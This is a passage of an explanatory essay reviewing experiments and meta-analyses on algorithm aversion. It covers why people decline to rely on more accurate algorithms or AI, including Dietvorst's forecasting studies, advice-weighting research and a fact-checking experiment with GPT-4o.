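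Most experiments began with practice on 15 students or 10 states. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, another made their own forecasts and then saw the answers, and a third did both. A control group skipped the practice. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In the main version of the admissions task, this choice covered ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, it covered one forecast, worth $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank it was off.

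The first admissions experiment had 361 participants. The second had 206, all of whom saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied the payment rule. In the third, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves. The airline experiments had 410 and 1,036 participants. The researchers had seen weaker results in similar studies before the smaller one, so they repeated it with more people to check that its results weren't due to chance.

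*An example data analysis* reanalyzes the original data from the first admissions experiment, and *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for the larger airline experiment. Both give the number of people who chose the model.

| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model, first admissions experiment | Chose the model, larger airline experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
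| Their own | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, by about 40 percentage points in the admissions task and 14 in the airline task. The drop was also statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment and in the experiment with another participant's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change participants' choices.

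The model outperformed people throughout. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Using the model's forecasts would have raised the average bonus from $1.38 to $1.78 in the first admissions experiment, and from 30 to 49 cents in the larger airline experiment. The sums are small, but the increases are more than a quarter and more than half, respectively.

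Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model make the smaller average error. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

### Testing the explanation

The explanation that Dietvorst and his co-authors offer has three premises and a conclusion:

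1. The model forecasts better than the person.
2. People who watch both forecast can see that it does.
3. The same error costs the model more confidence than it costs the person.
4. So people who have watched the model tend to choose the worse forecaster.

The error figures show that the model was better, but it is less clear whether participants could see this, at least in the admissions task. The model's lead across 15 students averaged 3.5 percentiles, with a standard deviation of 6.1 between participants. In the first experiment, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts did not see the model do better. If all of the variation in the lead were luck, participants would need to see forecasts for about 120 students for 95% of them to see the better forecaster ahead.

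The practice stage was even less informative about who more often made forecasts close enough to earn money. Judging from the bonuses, the model came within five percentiles about 18% of the time and participants about 14%. If each forecast is an independent draw, the model would make more of these close forecasts than the participant over 15 students only 52% of the time. They would tie 19% of the time, and the participant would make more 29% of the time.

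But this noise does not explain the drop. If participants had learned nothing from practicing on 15 students, they should have chosen as they would have without the practice, and most people without it chose the model. Something in the practice stage must have moved participants against the model. The drop was smaller in the airline task, where 230 of the 255 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Perhaps people keep more confidence in an algorithm when its lead is easier to see, but the two experiments also differed in their participants and stakes.

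They may have been moved by disappointment. In the first admissions experiment, the control group expected the model to come within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had watched only the model estimated 28%, which was still too high but much closer to the truth, so their loss of confidence was partly a correction.

The same may be true of the apparent double standard. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. (The true figures were about 6 and 2.) People who had watched the model expected 15 from it, and people who had tried the task expected 8 from themselves, about half the control group's estimate in each case. By this measure, people were no harsher on the model than on themselves, and their estimate for the model fell further only because it started higher.

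Other measures from the same experiment do suggest a double standard. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.75 in the control group and 3.34 among those who had watched it. Participants' confidence in themselves averaged 2.92 in the control group and 2.78 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sets of forecasts correctly judged their own average error to be 8.3 ranks, but overestimated the model's at 6.5, when it was 4.4. The control group, which had seen neither set, guessed 5.1 for the model. Watching the model therefore made people's estimates of its error less accurate, which would not have happened if it had only corrected expectations that were too high.

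None of the experiments matched the model's errors with human errors of the same size, so the premise about "the same error" goes slightly beyond the evidence. But people's own errors were usually larger, so they should have lost more confidence in themselves than in the model.

Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human. In the first admissions experiment, for example, people who saw both sets of forecasts were about equally confident in the model (2.63) and in themselves (2.66), and they expected the model to come within five percentiles slightly more often than they would (37% of the time against 32%). Yet 77% of them bet on themselves. The model's errors had removed the lead in confidence that it apparently needed to be chosen, even though they had not convinced participants that they were better forecasters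 than the model. Similarly, an operator who leans towards manual control needs to trust the automation more than herself before she switches it on.

Dietvorst and his co-authors report that lower confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the effect on choice, while confidence in the human forecaster did not. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have rated the model lower to justify having rejected it.

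### What one error by a fixed rule reveals

A person might defend her loss of confidence by saying that a fixed rule will repeat its mistakes, whereas she will learn from hers. Participants did rate humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, an error by the model would be a stronger reason to expect future errors than one of their own.

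A fixed rule's successes carry over to new cases as reliably as its errors, so the whole record matters. Participants also improved little between stages. In the second admissions experiment, where everyone practised, their average error was 29.1 percentiles in the practice stage and 28.6 in the paid stage, while the model's was 22.6 in both.

An error justifies caution when it reveals a kind of case that the model handles badly, as a broken leg would. The sensible response is then to overrule the model on cases of that kind and keep using it for the rest. Dietvorst's participants had to use the model for all of their paid forecasts or for none, so anyone who noticed a real weakness could act on it only by giving up the model.

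The usual test asks participants to abandon their own forecast in favour of the algorithm's, and later researchers have changed this part of the design. Kotzian and co-workers replaced the test for this reason in *Not So Averse After All*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people become more tolerant of a model's errors when they may adjust its forecasts.

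### A preference for near-perfect answers

Dietvorst later proposed a reason people might reject a good algorithm without having lost confidence in it. He and Soaham Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 participants for *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020). They found that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. A forecast that is 5 degrees out feels much worse than a perfect one, but a forecast that is 25 degrees out feels barely worse than one that is 20 degrees out.

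Someone with this preference may favour a method that is worse on average. Suppose a weather model's forecast of the daily high temperature is always off by 4 degrees. A neighbour's forecast is exactly right on three days out of ten and off by 7 degrees on the other seven. Her average error is larger, at 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 degrees, but she is sometimes exactly right and the model never is.

If a listener's annoyance grows in proportion to the error, he should prefer the model. But suppose it grows with the square root of the error, which is one simple form of diminishing sensitivity. The model's daily error of 4 degrees then causes √4 = 2 units of annoyance a day, while the neighbour's error of 7 degrees on 70% of days causes an average of 0.7 × √7, or about 1.85. The listener will therefore prefer the neighbour, which is reasonable if he really values exact answers that much, but a mistake if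 he loses money for every degree of error.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose between methods by how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. All else being equal, they preferred the method whose performance varied more. They were also less willing to use even the best possible algorithm in less predictable domains. The Chicago Booth article *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* interprets this as a willingness to take risks for exceptional accuracy rather than a dislike of algorithms. Dietvorst (2025) reported 16 further studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* and again concluded that people often care more about being right than about their average error.

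This preference cannot explain the 2015 results, because the model in those experiments produced more near-perfect answers than people did, and participants expected it to. In the larger airline experiment, Dietvorst and his co-authors looked at participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The preference matters where human forecasts vary more in accuracy than the algorithm's, as the neighbour's do.

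It also doesn't apply to a decision that is simply right or wrong, where all errors are the same size. A decider that is right 90% of the time is more likely to give a perfect answer than one that is right 60% of the time, and far more likely to get ten in a row right (35% against 0.6%). Even a perfectionist should therefore delegate to the more accurate one.

Such decisions could also depend on whether the algorithm meets a person's performance goal. In an experiment by Dietvorst that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. He argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it beats the alternative. A person with a target of 95% would then reject an AI that is right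 90% of the time, even if she is right only 60% of the time. This would also help explain why people who were equally confident in the human and the algorithm chose the human.

### Replications, failures and learning

At least one close replication has found the same error effect. *Replication report resources*, a set of course notes on repeating the 2015 work, lists a study by Jung and Seiter (2021) as the only published replication of the larger airline experiment. That study found a drop similar to the original 14 percentage points.

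Results are less consistent when people take advice instead of making one binding choice. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol) did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. This is evidence against a general preference for humans, but it does not establish how people respond to an error.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested the response to an error directly. Their participants managed flood protection on a river and had to estimate its water level ten times. After each estimate, they saw a forecast and could revise their answer. All participants saw the same forecasts, but half believed they came from an algorithm and half from a human expert. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, but the other nine were good.

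After the bad forecast, the weight people gave to the advice did not fall significantly more for the algorithm than for the expert. Over the following rounds, it rose more for the algorithm, by about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means fully adopting the advice.

With only 87 participants in the analysis, this is weak evidence against the error effect. The estimates are compatible with an extra fall in weight of about 0.3 for the algorithm immediately after the error, nearly as large as the average weight of 0.36. The design may also have reduced the effect, because participants saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods beside every forecast and could tell that the bad one was unusual. Dietvorst's participants had no such summary and had to judge the model from the cases they remembered.

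Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) came closer to full disclosure in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*. They told 143 German students that a computer's forecasts of whether a share price would rise or fall were right 70% of the time, and used test questions to check that the students understood. In each of 40 rounds, the students either made the forecast themselves or delegated it to the computer, and earned 50 cents if it was correct. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a student who always guessed could expect to earn €10, and one who always delegated could expect €14. Students could also work out the computer's forecast by hand, but only five did so consistently.

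Students delegated 25% of their decisions to the computer in the first five rounds, 42% in rounds 6 to 10, and 51% in the last five rounds, with no significant increase during the second half of the experiment. The computer was wrong about 30% of the time throughout, so seeing it err did not stop students from using it more.

After every round, each student saw a running total of her own earnings and of what she would have earned by always delegating. Dietvorst's participants had to keep track of this in their heads. The totals showed students what their own errors cost them, as well as the computer's. Filiz and colleagues think this feedback taught students to estimate their own ability better. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback and none with a human forecaster, so it cannshow how much of the rise in delegation came from the feedback, or whether students would have forgiven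 a human more readily. After 35 rounds, students still decided against using the computer nearly half the time.

### Told 90%, then watching it fail

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and learns that an AI is right 90% of the time. If she fully believes the 90% figure, the AI's first failure gives her no new information, since she already expected it to fail one time in ten.

If she has some doubt, a failure should lower her confidence, but less than one might think. Suppose she is 80% sure that the AI is right 90% of the time, and otherwise fears that it is right only 60% of the time, as she is. Her odds that the AI is 90% accurate are then 4 to 1. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each error multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the first answer is wrong, her odds fall to even, and she should expect the AI to be right 75% of the time, which is still better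 than her 60%. If the next nine answers are correct, her odds rise to about 38 to 1, so one failure in ten answers should leave her more confident in the AI than she was at the start.

The error effect instead predicts that she will delegate readily at first, then pull back after the AI's first failure, and by more than she would after an equally serious failure of her own. But the AI fails once for every four times that she does. If she judges both by their errors, she must weigh each of the AI's failures more than four times as heavily as her own to rate herself above it.

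Telling people how accurate an algorithm is should also weaken the effect. Dietvorst's participants knew only that thoughtful analysts had built the model, and they expected far too much of it. Someone who has been told that a model is right 90% of the time has less reason to be disappointed when it fails one time in ten. The flood and share-price experiments fit this, since participants in both knew how accurate the forecasts were and used them more as the rounds went on.

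The error effect also cannot explain why people decline to delegate before they have seen the AI err. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 10% chance of having failed after one decision, 52% after seven and 88% after twenty. If the effect explained the refusals in the 2026 experiment, where people delegated 57.7% of decisions to such an AI, delegation should have started high and fallen after failures. If it was already low in the first round, participants either distrusted AI before the experiment or refused for another reason. Dietvorst and his co-authors acknowledged this gap in their explanation. In the two control groups in the table, 35% and 46% of people bet on their own forecasts without having seen the model make a mistake.

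## Whether people object to advice because a machine gives it

If people bet on their own forecasts rather than a model's before they have seen the model make a mistake, they may simply not want a machine's help. To test this, researchers can give two groups the same advice, tell one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from people, and compare how much each group relies on it. Because the advice is the same, any difference in reliance comes from the label and what people infer from it.

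### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran this test on several tasks. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed to either an algorithm or the average participant in an earlier study, and guessed again. The estimate was the average guess of 415 people, and averaging is a simple algorithm, so both labels were true. It was one pound below the man's actual weight.

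Other participants forecast how ten songs would rank on the next Billboard chart, or predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a date with someone in a photograph. In a repeat of the weight task, the human advice came from a single participant. Each time, people relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
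|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting song ranks | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing the weight again, one human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The matchmaking result was the opposite of what specialists expected. Logg and her co-authors showed the materials to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement, and offered a prize for accurately predicting what participants had done. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than the human advice, but participants gave it 0.12 more.

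This does not show that people like machines. Participants learned almost nothing about the algorithm, so the label was also a hint about the quality of the advice. Anyone who expected an algorithm to be more accurate than a crowd had good reason to give its advice more weight. In the first experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice but not to human advice, which fits the idea that they were acting on a belief about what calculation can do.

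People who favoured the algorithm still relied on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues described the human adviser as one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm as based on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. If everyone's errors are independent and of similar size, the best weight is 0.5 for one other person's guess and 314/315, or almost 1, for an average of 314 guesses. By that standard, participants underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

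### Another person or oneself

Someone deciding whether to delegate usually chooses between a machine and herself, so her opinion of human advisers may matter little. Logg and her co-authors measured how much the alternative to the algorithm matters, using the airline task from the 2015 work on algorithm aversion. Their 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before they had made an estimate or seen the algorithm's. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves.

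The two groups had similar confidence in the algorithm, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72. They differed in their confidence in the alternative, which they rated at 2.86 when it was their own estimate and 2.53 when it was another participant's. Although people choosing between themselves and the algorithm had more confidence in the algorithm on average, a third of them still chose their own estimate.

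These figures put a rough limit on how much a preference for human judgement can explain. In the group that could choose between a stranger and the algorithm, 12% chose the stranger, compared with 34% who chose themselves in the group that could do so. If a general preference for humans is equally common in both groups, it accounts for at most 12 of those 34 percentage points, or about a third. The other 22 points come from people preferring their own judgement in particular, whether because they overrate it or because they want to make the decision themselves.

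The same distinction matters for experts. In another experiment, 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public guessed the man's weight and made three forecasts, one of them about when Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The public again relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, so their response to the algorithm does not show a particular distrust of machines. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

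### Expecting less of machines and disliking them

A person may mark down a machine's work because she expects machines to do worse, or because she dislikes accepting their work however good it is. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapted an economic model of gender discrimination to separate the two. In slightly simplified notation, it gives

aversion = w(H − M) + D.

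H and M are the average abilities that the person expects of humans and machines, and D is how much more she dislikes accepting a machine's work than a human's. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much she knows about the work in front of her:

w = p / (p + e),

where p is the precision of her prior expectation (the inverse of its variance) and e is the precision of her evidence about this piece of work.

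Suppose she expects humans to score 70 out of 100 and machines 60, and that her dislike of machines adds 2 points to her aversion. If she has no evidence about the work, w is 1 and her aversion is 12 points. If her evidence is three times as precise as her expectation, w falls to 0.25 and her aversion to 4.5 points. If she can see exactly how good the work is, w is 0 and her aversion is 2 points.

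Good information about an AI's accuracy should remove the part of aversion that comes from low expectations of machines. In the 2026 experiment where people knew for certain that an AI was 90% accurate, anyone who believed the figure had no reason to expect less of the AI because it was a machine. They might still have made a decision themselves because they disliked using the AI, or for reasons outside the model, such as overestimating their own ability.

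Antoniou tested the model online in March 2025 with 349 people in the United Kingdom. They judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct and earned 50 pence for each correct judgement. Some read that economists had supplied the answers, others read that AI chatbots had, and the rest read nothing about the source. Some participants got questions whose answers could be calculated, while others got policy questions, such as whether rent limits would relieve a housing crisis. If people expect less of machines, the stated source should matter most for policy questions, because those answers are harder to judge on their content alone.

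Participants showed no significant aversion to chatbots' advice on either policy questions or calculable ones. Converted into approval rates, the results for policy questions favour economists by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval from about 4 points in favour of chatbots to 9 in favour of economists). The results for calculable questions favour chatbots by 1.2 points (from about 9 points in favour of chatbots to 6 in favour of economists). Participants do seem to have noticed the labels, since naming either source on the calculable questions raised approval by 10 to 12 points compared with naming none.

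The intervals do not rule out a modest dislike, and Antoniou estimates that the test of the policy questions had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. It is also easier to be impartial when judging an answer than when handing over a decision. She suggests that aversion may matter more in delegation, where people may regret having trusted an algorithm if things go badly.

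### Jokes, patients and moral choices

People object to machines more often when a task seems to call for taste, personal knowledge or conscience than when it has a right answer, such as a man's weight or a song's chart position.

In *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), people rated how far they would trust an algorithm or a qualified human with tasks ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music. Participants trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026). They trusted algorithms less with subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition, than with objective ones, whose results can be measured. According to Antoniou's summary of the finding, people think algorithms lack the human-like abilities that subjective tasks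 require.

That seems to conflict with the matchmaking experiment, where people gave an algorithm more weight on a question of romantic attraction. But Castelo and his co-authors asked people to rate their trust, whereas the matchmakers were given a number they could use to improve a prediction. The ratings were also a harder test for the algorithm because they compared it with a pilot or a doctor, while the matchmaking experiment compared it with 48 anonymous strangers.

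In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge attributed patients' reluctance to use automated medical care to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will miss what is unusual about a particular patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance went away when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when a doctor kept the final decision.

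A patient with this worry is making a claim about accuracy. She thinks the program's inputs leave out some decisive fact about her, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. An average success rate of 90% does not settle her worry, because she expects to be one of the exceptions. Results for patients like her might, if she accepts that they are like her. But most patients cannot be exceptions, so if most of them refuse a better program on these grounds, many must be wrong.

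The objection to machines making moral decisions is harder to answer with better evidence. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of choices in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these choices even when the outcome was good, which the researchers traced to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. Some of these people may think, like the judge who believes that a defendant is owed reasons, that a being without feelings should not decide who gets hurt. Refusing for this considered reason need not be under-reliance, but the reason does not obviously apply to a task with a right answer and nobody to harm.

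### Two meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) includes all three of these papers and the 2019 work by Logg and her co-authors. It combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI when they both think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Coders rated the tasks on both points.

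People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and humans by 0.50 when either failed. MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, gives sales forecasting and estimating the period of a painting as examples of tasks where people favour AI. The school's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives skin cancer as an example of the opposite. Patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel that medical decisions require understanding their own circumstances.

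The figure of 0.50 combines different kinds of refusal. People who think a human is more capable can prefer the human without disliking machines. Cases where AI seemed more capable but the task seemed to call for personal treatment are more telling. For these, Qin and colleagues report a preference for humans of 0.43 in supplementary results that exclude eight outliers. But that estimate comes from only 27 of the 406 effects, and if Longoni and colleagues are right, some of the preference reflects a belief that the machine would do worse for the particular patient.

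How emotional a task is seems to matter less than one might expect. When the researchers classified tasks by emotion instead of by the need for personal treatment, people showed no aversion to capable AI on either emotional tasks (they leaned towards it by 0.18) or unemotional ones (0.07). This fits the matchmaking result.

Both conditions for preferring AI seem to hold when a task is impersonal and has right answers and the AI is known to be 90% accurate, at least for people who think they are less accurate than that. The framework therefore predicts that these people will favour the AI, which makes their reluctance to delegate more puzzling.

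Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found that people preferred humans to AI by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person rating a human would give a better rating than a randomly chosen person rating an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Reactions were worst to robots, and worse in transport and public safety than in business.

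The average has also shrunk, from 0.42 in research between 2015 and 2019 to 0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. In the later period people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, though they still felt slightly less warmly towards it.

In these studies, people preferred experts to AI by 0.27 but had almost no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01 in favour of AI). About four fifths of the effects came from comparisons with an expert, so the overall average mostly describes people who could turn to a doctor, a financial adviser or another trained person. It is weak evidence about people whose only alternative is their own guess.

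Across 102 effects where the AI performed as well as the human, people still preferred the human by 0.23. These effects come closest to a test with quality held equal, and they are some evidence for a dislike of AI that does not depend on accuracy. Across 35 effects where the AI was better, the preference for the human was 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

Most of this evidence is opinion. Only 67 of the 440 effects (15%) came from observed behaviour, and only 52 (12%) came from experiments that gave participants a financial reason to choose well. The preference for humans was 0.14 in observed behaviour and 0.23 in everything else, but the difference could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues found that where people favour AI, their attitudes favour it more strongly than their behaviour does. Together, the two analyses suggest that people's behaviour may be closer to neutral than their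 opinions, whichever way those opinions lean.

### Preferring one adviser and following another

People can prefer one adviser to another and still rely equally on advice from both. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported in 2026 that most participants preferred human financial advisers to AI ones, but that advice from either affected their decisions equally.

Musso and Kappes (2023) described a design that can test whether people's preference for a human or AI adviser affects how much they rely on the advice, which a survey of preferences alone cannot do. They asked participants which kind of adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game for money with advice from either a human or an AI. One experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the other had 578 participants and 26 rounds. If preference determined reliance, people who wanted a human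 and got an AI would adjust their investments less in response to the advice.

People may even follow an AI more readily than a person. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between two index funds, one of which was always cheaper. Participants earned more for choosing well, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers, who were paid to persuade, had significantly less influence. The chatbot and the humans made their own arguments, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of labelling an adviser as an AI or a human. But any dislike of machines was too weak to protect participants from bad advice, even when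 they knew that the bank behind the chatbot stood to gain from the sale.

Language models show a similar gap between ratings and choices. Bo and colleagues asked eight models, all available by mid-2024, to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, 26 of them from Castelo and colleagues. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked which predictor they would bet $100 on. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that always picked the better one would have bet on each equally often.

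When asked to bet, the models favoured the algorithm. They chose it about 70% of the time when predicting student performance or reoffending, and 53% of the time when predicting heart disease, where they chose the human 35% of the time and expressed no preference in the rest. These models are now old, and their output is not evidence of what people want. But the experiment illustrates how the same system can give opposite answers when asked about trust and when asked to bet. A company that asked such a model whether to rely on an algorithm would have got a more cautious answer than the model's own bets implied.

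### The size of the dislike

Most of the evidence for a dislike of machines comes from ratings, so turning it into a delegation rate takes some guesswork. Suppose that willingness to delegate follows a normal distribution, that people delegate when it passes a threshold, and that without any dislike they would hand 95% of decisions to an AI known to be 90% accurate. The average effect that Zehnle and her co-authors found, 0.21 standard deviations, would lower the rate to about 92%. Lowering it to the 57.7% in the 2026 experiment would take an effect of about 1.45 standard deviations, seven times as large. If people would delegate only 80% of decisions without any dislike, the effect would still have to be three times the average, and something other than dislike would have to explain why they kept the other 20%.

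People dislike AI much more in some settings than they do on average. The effects in the meta-analysis vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a preference for humans of 1.20 to a preference for AI of 0.78. But a laboratory task with a right answer and a disclosed success rate has few of the features that make people hostile to machines.

The airline task suggests a higher limit. In that task, a general preference for human judgement could explain up to about a third of the choices that people made in favour of themselves. If the same proportion applied in the 2026 experiment, this preference would account for at most 15 of the 42 percentage points that people did not delegate. Even this limit is probably too high, because participants in the airline task had no accuracy figures. Some of those who chose a stranger over the algorithm may have thought the stranger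 was more accurate, and full disclosure would correct that mistake.

A direct test would replace the AI with a person whose accuracy is also known to be 90%. If participants kept just as many decisions for themselves, they could not be keeping them because the AI is a machine. If they delegated more to the person, the difference would measure how much being a machine matters.

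## Overrating one's own judgement

People also make too little use of advice from other humans, so they might not rely much more on a person known to be right 90% of the time than on an equally accurate AI. If so, much of the apparent distrust of machines may come from people overrating their own judgement.

### Discounting human advice

Advice from someone equally good at a task should get a weight of 0.5 if the two people's errors are independent, but people usually give it only 0.2 to 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the research on advice.

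Discounting advice reduces accuracy more when several people give it. Yaniv (2012) describes earlier work in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight of them. If everyone, including the participant, is equally accurate, two advisers should together get a weight of 2/3 and eight should get 8/9.

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Someone estimating the calories in an orange may remember working from the label on a juice carton, while the adviser's number comes without any reasoning. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes supporting evidence that people combine other people's estimates well when their own is not among them. They can evidently average estimates, but they treat their own as special. A simpler explanation is that people think they are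 better judges than the adviser. The two explanations are compatible, since an estimate probably feels more reliable to people who know the reasons for it.

Some discounting of advice is sensible. In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), participants who knew more about the subject discounted advice more, as they should if their own errors are smaller. Participants also gave less weight to advice that was further from their first estimate. This protects them from an adviser's bad guesses, but it also means that they listen least when their own estimate is far off. Taking advice still made them more accurate, though not as much as it could have.

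*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis as the chapter on context, offers a broader defence. People bring habits into the laboratory from a world where trusting others too much can do serious harm. Caution makes sense with advisers who may be careless or have something to gain, but it makes less sense when an experimenter has disclosed the adviser's accuracy and the adviser has no stake in the outcome.

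Something like the error effect also seems to apply to human advisers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A person who drops an AI after one bad answer may therefore be treating it much as she would a colleague.

### Two mistakes with the same result

Suppose a person's estimates have an error variance of 4 (a typical error of 2) and an AI's have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

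Anna's error variance is 4, but she thinks it is 1, the same as the AI's, so she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Ben judges his error correctly but thinks the AI's variance is 4, so he gives its estimate a weight of 4 / (4 + 4), which is also 0.5. Their final estimates each have an error variance of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The best weight would have given a variance of 0.8, and copying the AI would have given 1.

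Anna and Ben behave identically, but evidence of the AI's accuracy would correct only Ben's mistake.

An experimenter who records only their final estimates cannot tell Anna from Ben, but asking how sure they are would help. Anna believes her final estimate has an error variance of 1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5, and Ben believes his has an error variance of 1 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The true error variance is 1.25, so Anna is too sure of her answer and Ben is not sure enough.

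People can also give an AI too little weight because they overlook how much their information overlaps with the AI's. The economist Alex Moehring described this bias in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate rises from 0.8 to 1, because the person's estimate no longer adds any information. Someone who judges both variances correctly but treats the errors as independent would still give the AI's estimate a weight of only 0.8.

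### The fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested whether people are more like Anna or Ben. Their participants, American adults recruited online, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and the screen linked to a Google search. For each statement, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was to be true, and an answer above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning another $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

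The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers grouped statements with similar raw scores from the model and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. As a result, about 80% of the statements with an AI probability of 80% were true. Participants read an explanation of this and answered questions that checked their understanding. They therefore knew how reliable the AI was on each statement, which they could not have learned from an overall accuracy figure.

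In the first stage, held in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each statement was true. The researchers used their answers to estimate V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. The natural comparison is with someone who just copies the AI. That person answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so they are right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

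Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. When the AI gave a statement a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI at any value of x, because she would overrule it only when her own information made the opposite answer more likely, and otherwise copy it. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it cannot explain the shortfall by itself, since copying the AI takes no effort.

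### Too much weight on one's own evidence

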